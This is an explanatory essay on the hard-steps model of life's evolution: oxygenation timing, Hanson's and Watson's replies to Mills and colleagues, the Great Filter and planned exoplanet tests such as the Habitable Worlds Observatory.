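The evidence on timing is clearest for humans. The air has reliably held enough oxygen for people, and for fire, for about 400 million years. Watson's view that a technological species could have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years may start that period slightly too early, but there was enough oxygen for most of it.

The implications of this wait depend on what had to happen during it. Suppose only one random step was needed and the window will stay open for another billion years. If the step typically took 50 million years, a wait of 400 million would be very surprising. Typical times of 400 million years and of many billions fit the wait almost equally well, since the shorter time makes the observed date only about 1.3 times as probable, given that the step happened before the window closed. The wait is therefore evidence against a very easy step, but it barely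 distinguishes a moderately easy step from a hard one.

Humans may also have appeared late because their evolution took many steps, including moving onto land, becoming mammals and evolving large brains. Watson acknowledges that a long series of innovations, each leading predictably to the next, could explain the late arrival without any unlikely event, or hard step. In that case, low oxygen would have prevented humans from appearing before 400 million years ago but wouldn't have determined when they appeared after that.

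### Whether oxygen was only a matter of time

The windows also depend on one another. Nearly all the oxygen in the air came from photosynthesis, so if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, the windows for complex cells, animals and humans were also unlikely to open. If it evolved on only one in a million planets with life, at most about one in a million of them would ever become suitable for animals, however quickly animals then evolved.

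Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthesis existed, an oxygen-rich atmosphere would form given enough time. If photosynthesis arose just before the Great Oxidation Event, then within about 100,000 years the new oxygen overwhelmed the gases that consumed it. If it arose hundreds of millions of years earlier, oxygen could not build up until the planet changed, such as by more volcanoes erupting above sea level or the mix of rocks in the continents shifting. The slow cooling of Earth's interior caused those changes, so they would have come eventually.

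The evidence favours the slower possibility. Kasting and Ji cite chemical signs that microbes were producing oxygen by 3.0 Ga and much more of it by 2.7 Ga, and Watson puts the delay at about half a billion years. Oxygenation could still have been inevitable on Earth, but the delay makes the outcome depend more on the kind of planet, because one with a different interior might supply oxygen-consuming gases for much longer.

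The last big rise in oxygen is harder to treat as automatic. Wang and Li attribute it largely to the spread of land plants. If they are right, the human window opened only because several earlier biological steps, including the origin of complex cells, had already happened. Mills and colleagues point instead to models in which, once photosynthesis exists, the ordinary cycling of elements eventually raises oxygen to modern levels, in stages and without a special trigger.

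Mills and colleagues concede that all this requires a suitable planet. A planet's mass, composition and distance from its star may be try-once steps, conditions that a planet either meets at the start or never meets. On some planets with photosynthesis, oxygen production might never exceed consumption, or oxygen might build up too late for anything like humans to evolve. Oxygen could also build up faster than it did on Earth, and nobody knows how typical Earth's pace is.

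This uncertainty brings back the coincidence that Carter began with. If geology took about 4 Gyr to make the air breathable, and Earth is habitable for about 5.6 Gyr, two durations with largely separate causes are again similar. Mills and colleagues suggest that Earth may have been slow compared with other inhabited planets. But if most planets are even slower, Carter's selection effect applies to geology instead of biology, and observers should expect to find themselves late in the life of a rare planet whose air became breathable before the planet stopped being habitable. Mills and colleagues accept that unlikely rises in oxygen would be "geologic" hard steps, even if there were no biological ones.

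## Hanson's and Watson's replies, and what other planets could show

Hanson answered Mills and colleagues in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*. He grants that any one of the great transitions could have been delayed until the environment allowed it, since nobody knows enough to rule that out. But he doubts that the environment explains the timing of them all. The gaps between the transitions are similar to one another and to the time Earth has left. He cannot see how this could be "anything other than a remarkable coincidence" without hard steps.

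### The coincidence objection

Hanson sorts the events on the way to a civilization into four kinds:

- In an enabling step, some condition changes and makes a new development possible.
- In a delay, a process takes a roughly fixed time to finish.
- In a repeated try, which he calls "try-try", a search for a rare solution has the same chance of success in every period. Carter's hard steps are repeated tries with very long expected waits.
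- In a try-once step, a system settles permanently into one state, which may or may not be the right one.

Hard steps that can be tried repeatedly naturally spread out across the available time. Enabling steps and delays can take any length of time, and a long series of easy tries looks much like a delay. A step that can be tried only once makes success rarer but doesn't affect when it comes. Mills and colleagues explain the past through enabling steps and delays, so they need another explanation for the regular timing.

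The match between the average gap and the time left is only weak evidence for hard steps. The average gap between the five candidate steps is 0.84 Gyr, and about 1 Gyr remains. If all five were hard steps, the time left would fall within a factor of two of the average gap about 43% of the time. If the two were unrelated, and the time left could equally well have been anything up to the 5.4 Gyr that Carter originally assumed, it would fall within that range about 23% of the time. On these assumptions, the match favours hard steps by a factor of slightly less than two.

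The similarity of the gaps is probably better evidence, because delays with separate causes could have differed by factors of a hundred. How much better depends on how much such delays could have varied, which nobody knows. Even hard steps would produce gaps this similar only about one time in ten.

Mills and colleagues respond to the coincidence by suggesting that Earth may have been slow to develop air that humans can breathe. If such air usually develops much faster, most civilizations arise on younger planets, and ours is a late one. For illustration, if a planet could take anything from 0.5 to 50 Gyr to develop breathable air, with equal probability for each factor of ten, about half of all planets would succeed within 5.6 Gyr. About one in eight of those would take at least as long as Earth's 4.2 Gyr. Our late arrival might then be only a mild coincidence, and intelligent life could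 still be common.

However, if planets typically take much longer than 5.6 Gyr, geologic hard steps would make civilizations rare again. Earth's history alone cannot show which case applies.

Hanson first wrote about a preprint of the paper, whose abstract described humans as having evolved "on time". The published abstract omits that phrase. In a note added in February 2025, Hanson pointed out that the published version had corrected an error about his work and added a mention of try-once steps. He still found no explanation in it of why we see no civilizations spreading through space.

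### Watson's compromise

Watson keeps the hard steps but drops the assumption that each one can happen as soon as the previous one has. In his version, some steps start a slow planet-wide change, and the next step cannot happen until it is complete. He includes a delay of about 0.5 Gyr before the Great Oxidation Event and adds another of 1 Gyr or more after the origin of complex cells.

In his explanation of the second delay, complex cells slowly diversified into algae, fungi and the ancestors of animals. Algae and fungi then spread over the land and broke down rock, which removed carbon dioxide from the air and cooled the planet. The resulting global glaciations may have helped animals evolve by isolating small populations, in which cooperating cells were safer from invasion by cells that exploited them. Watson notes that a geological event, such as the breakup of a supercontinent, could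 have caused the glaciations instead. If so, the length of this delay had little to do with complex cells and could be very different on another planet.

To see how delays affect the number of hard steps, let T be the habitable lifetime and D the total length of the delays. Cut the delays out of the timeline, which leaves a length of T − D. The n hard steps fall at random on this shorter line, so the expected date of the last one is n(T − D)/(n + 1). All the delays come before the last step, so putting them back adds D:

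n(T − D)/(n + 1) + D = (nT + D)/(n + 1)

Setting this equal to t, the date of our own arrival, gives the best-fitting number of steps:

n = (t − D)/(T − t)

With t at 4.6 Gyr and T at 5.6 Gyr, the denominator is 1 Gyr, so n is 4.6 minus the delay in Gyr, and each Gyr of delay removes one hard step. Watson uses slightly different figures, with humans arriving 80% of the way through a lifetime of about 5.7 Gyr. He gets four steps without delays and between two and three with a delay of 1.5 Gyr. One of these is the origin of humans, which leaves one or two earlier steps. His preferred candidates for those are photosynthesis and complex cells.

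The result is sensitive to how long the biosphere will last:

| Habitable time left | n with no delay | n with 1.5 Gyr of delay | n with 3 Gyr of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Gyr | 9.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.0 Gyr | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 Gyr | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

If the biosphere lasts another 1.9 Gyr, Watson's delays leave fewer than two hard steps, including the origin of humans.

The formula also connects Carter's model with the alternative. With no delay, it reduces to Carter's result. If a shortage of oxygen held humans back for the first 4.2 Gyr, and 1 Gyr remains, n falls to 0.4, and no hard step may be necessary. But counting all 4.2 Gyr as delay assumes that evolution spent none of that time waiting for a hard step, which is what the two sides disagree about. Hanson also allows for delays, saying that if there was even one hard step, Carter's model still applies to the time left after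 subtracting them.

Fewer hard steps do not necessarily make intelligent life more common. Five steps that each had a one in ten chance would all succeed on one planet in 100,000, while two steps that each had a one in a million chance would both succeed on one in a trillion. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, used the model to study how hard it is to produce human-level intelligence. They concluded that probably at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

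### The Great Filter

Hanson's remaining complaint was that the preprint had described the Great Filter as a single step. The Great Filter is his name for whatever makes it extremely unlikely that dead matter leads to a civilization visible across space. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) describes the calculation he used to introduce the idea in the 1990s. He supposed nine hard biological steps, each with about a 1% chance of happening in the time it took on Earth. He also gave a 1% chance to a planet having a suitable star and orbit, and another 1% to a civilization not destroying itself. Multiplying these eleven factors gives a chance of 10⁻²² per star. The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so we would expect it to contain roughly one expanding civilization. Hanson did not measure any of these probabilities, but the example shows how a filter can consist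 of many obstacles instead of a single nearly impossible one.

If the steps behind us were easy, more of the filter must lie ahead. Hanson estimates that a civilization visible from very far away arises only about once per million galaxies. If the average galaxy produced a thousand civilizations at our level, only one in a billion of them could go on to expand visibly.

Hanson thinks that if humans expand, we will probably do it in much less than a million years. That is too little time for another hard step of Carter's kind, so he expects only short delays and try-once steps from here on. Without hard steps in the past, one of those try-once steps would have to be extremely unlikely to succeed, or visible expansion might be impossible. He says Mills and colleagues do not mention this problem. That is a little unfair, because their published paper does consider that technological species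 might be common but never spread, either because something destroys them all or an older civilization stops them. It does not discuss how reliable such an obstacle would have to be.

An obstacle that stops all but one civilization in a billion is hard to find. To be that obstacle, nuclear war or pandemics would have to destroy almost every civilization, however different their biology and politics. An artificial superintelligence that destroyed its makers might not stop expansion either, since it could be better suited to space travel than they were. A physical or economic limit on growth would apply more widely. Wilman and colleagues point out that if human energy use kept growing by 2.6% a year, the waste heat would begin to warm Earth directly by 2250. They suggest that civilizations may last only if they stabilize their population and energy use, and that those that do might never become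 visible from far away.

Mills and colleagues also question whether the silence needs explaining. They say that most researchers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence are not puzzled that they have found nothing, because they have searched so little of what there is to search. Spahn and Teufl (2026) quantify this argument in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*. In their model, life on each habitable planet moves at random between four stages, from no life to a civilization that sends and receives signals. They calculate the probability that a signal from within a limited distance would have reached Earth during the roughly 65 years in which we could have noticed it. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median probability is below 42%. It falls below 6% if life usually takes about 4.5 billion years to reach our stage, as it did on Earth.

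These results help explain why we have received no signals, but the model does not include civilizations that spread from star to star. For that case, Mills and colleagues give the usual estimate that even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years. Wilman and colleagues make the same distinction when they consider the objection that the search has barely begun. They argue that the last stage of Hanson's filter is an explosion of colonies, and that we would already have noticed one.

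The absence of colonies shows that visible expansion is rare, at least in our part of the universe. Intelligent species could still be common if they almost always stay near home, or they could be very rare and usually expand. Mills and colleagues' proposal covers only the steps up to a civilization like ours, so the absence of colonies counts against it only to the extent that such civilizations tend to expand. Hanson's objection still has some force, because very few civilizations would have to expand for us to see colonies. But he is comparing an unknown obstacle in the past with another in the future, and we cannot tell from the absence of colonies which is real.

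Life on Mars would be more informative, provided it had begun independently of life on Earth. Two origins around the same star would make the origin of life a much less plausible hard step, and more of any filter would have to come later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written that, for this reason, he hopes Mars is sterile. Watson mentions, however, that bacteria may be able to travel between planets inside rocks, in which case Martian life could be related to our own.

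### Testing the models on other planets

Planets around other stars offer a larger sample. Astronomers can work out which gases an atmosphere contains from its spectrum, the pattern of wavelengths in the light that reaches us. Mills and colleagues propose using these observations to distinguish between their model and the alternatives. The predictions depend on which step, if any, was hard:

| Hard step | Oxygen-free atmospheres with signs of life | Oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life | Signs of technology |
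|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| Photosynthesis, or the build-up of oxygen | Possibly common | Rare | Rare |
| Only complex cells or intelligence | Possibly common | Possibly common | Rare |
| None | Common on younger planets | Common on older planets | Common on planets that are old enough |

Watson expects the outcome in the second row. He thinks astronomers may find planets with simple microbes but will "almost certainly" not find an oxygen-rich atmosphere like Earth's. He suggests that finding such an atmosphere might falsify the hard-steps model.

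That goes too far, because it would be strong evidence only against photosynthesis and the build-up of oxygen being hard. As the third row shows, complex cells or human-like intelligence could still be extremely unlikely. A single clear case would still be valuable, because if only one suitable planet in a million had an oxygen-rich atmosphere produced by life, the chance of finding one in a sample of 25 would be about one in 40,000.

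Oxygen alone would not be clear evidence of life, since it can build up without it. For example, ultraviolet light splits water vapour into hydrogen and oxygen, and the lighter hydrogen can escape into space, leaving the oxygen behind. Chemical reactions on a planet's surface might also produce oxygen. Watson therefore recommends looking for methane as well. Oxygen and methane destroy each other, so if a planet has plenty of both, something must be replacing them, and life is a good explanation. The Galileo spacecraft detected this combination when it observed Earth.

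Mills and colleagues expect young planets to lack oxygen even if there are no hard steps, so finding a young planet without oxygen would not count against their view. But as Spahn and Teufl note, the ages of stars are difficult to measure. Astronomers have to infer them from indirect signs such as how fast a star rotates.

The main telescope planned for this work is NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory. *Early Exploration of the Scientific Discovery Space for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (Dressing, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept for a space telescope about 6 metres across. It would survey a hundred or more nearby Sun-like stars and look for signs of life in the atmospheres of about 25 potentially Earth-like planets.

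Finding no oxygen on any of those 25 planets would be evidence against the claim that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common. If one planet in five had detectable oxygen, the chance of missing it on all 25 would be about 0.4%. If only half the planets were old enough to have developed oxygen, that chance would rise to about 7%. If one planet in a hundred had oxygen, the chance of finding none would be 78%. A sample of this size therefore could not distinguish a frequency of one in a hundred from one in a trillion, and only a frequency near one in a trillion would support the extreme rarity that Hanson has in mind.

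Angerhausen, Balbi and Kovačević (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, studied the value of such null results more carefully. They found that astronomers would need to observe about 40 planets without a detection to conclude with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one in five has the feature they are looking for. Lowering the limit to one in ten would take about 80 planets. They also considered the Large Interferometer for Exoplanets, another proposed space mission, and concluded that both missions' target samples are large enough to give useful estimates.

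A null result would also have several possible causes. Photosynthesis might rarely evolve, or it might evolve easily but volcanic gases might keep consuming the oxygen it produces. Life might also be present without changing the atmosphere enough for us to detect it.

Detecting signs of technology on other planets would test the final steps, which detecting oxygen cannot do. Finding such signs on many older planets would be the best evidence for Mills and colleagues' model. But Wilman and colleagues point out that the signs our own civilization produces are difficult to detect from other stars and have existed for only a tiny fraction of Earth's history. Failing to find any would therefore be weak evidence about how often civilizations like ours arise.

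Mills and colleagues expect observations in the near future to distinguish between the models, but the most important observations are probably decades away. NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory is due for its concept review at the end of this decade (Tomaswick, *How NASA Plans to Build the Habitable Worlds Observatory*, 2026) and is expected to launch in the 2040s (Royal Astronomical Society, *UK in pole position to lead key instrument in NASA's hunt*, 2026).
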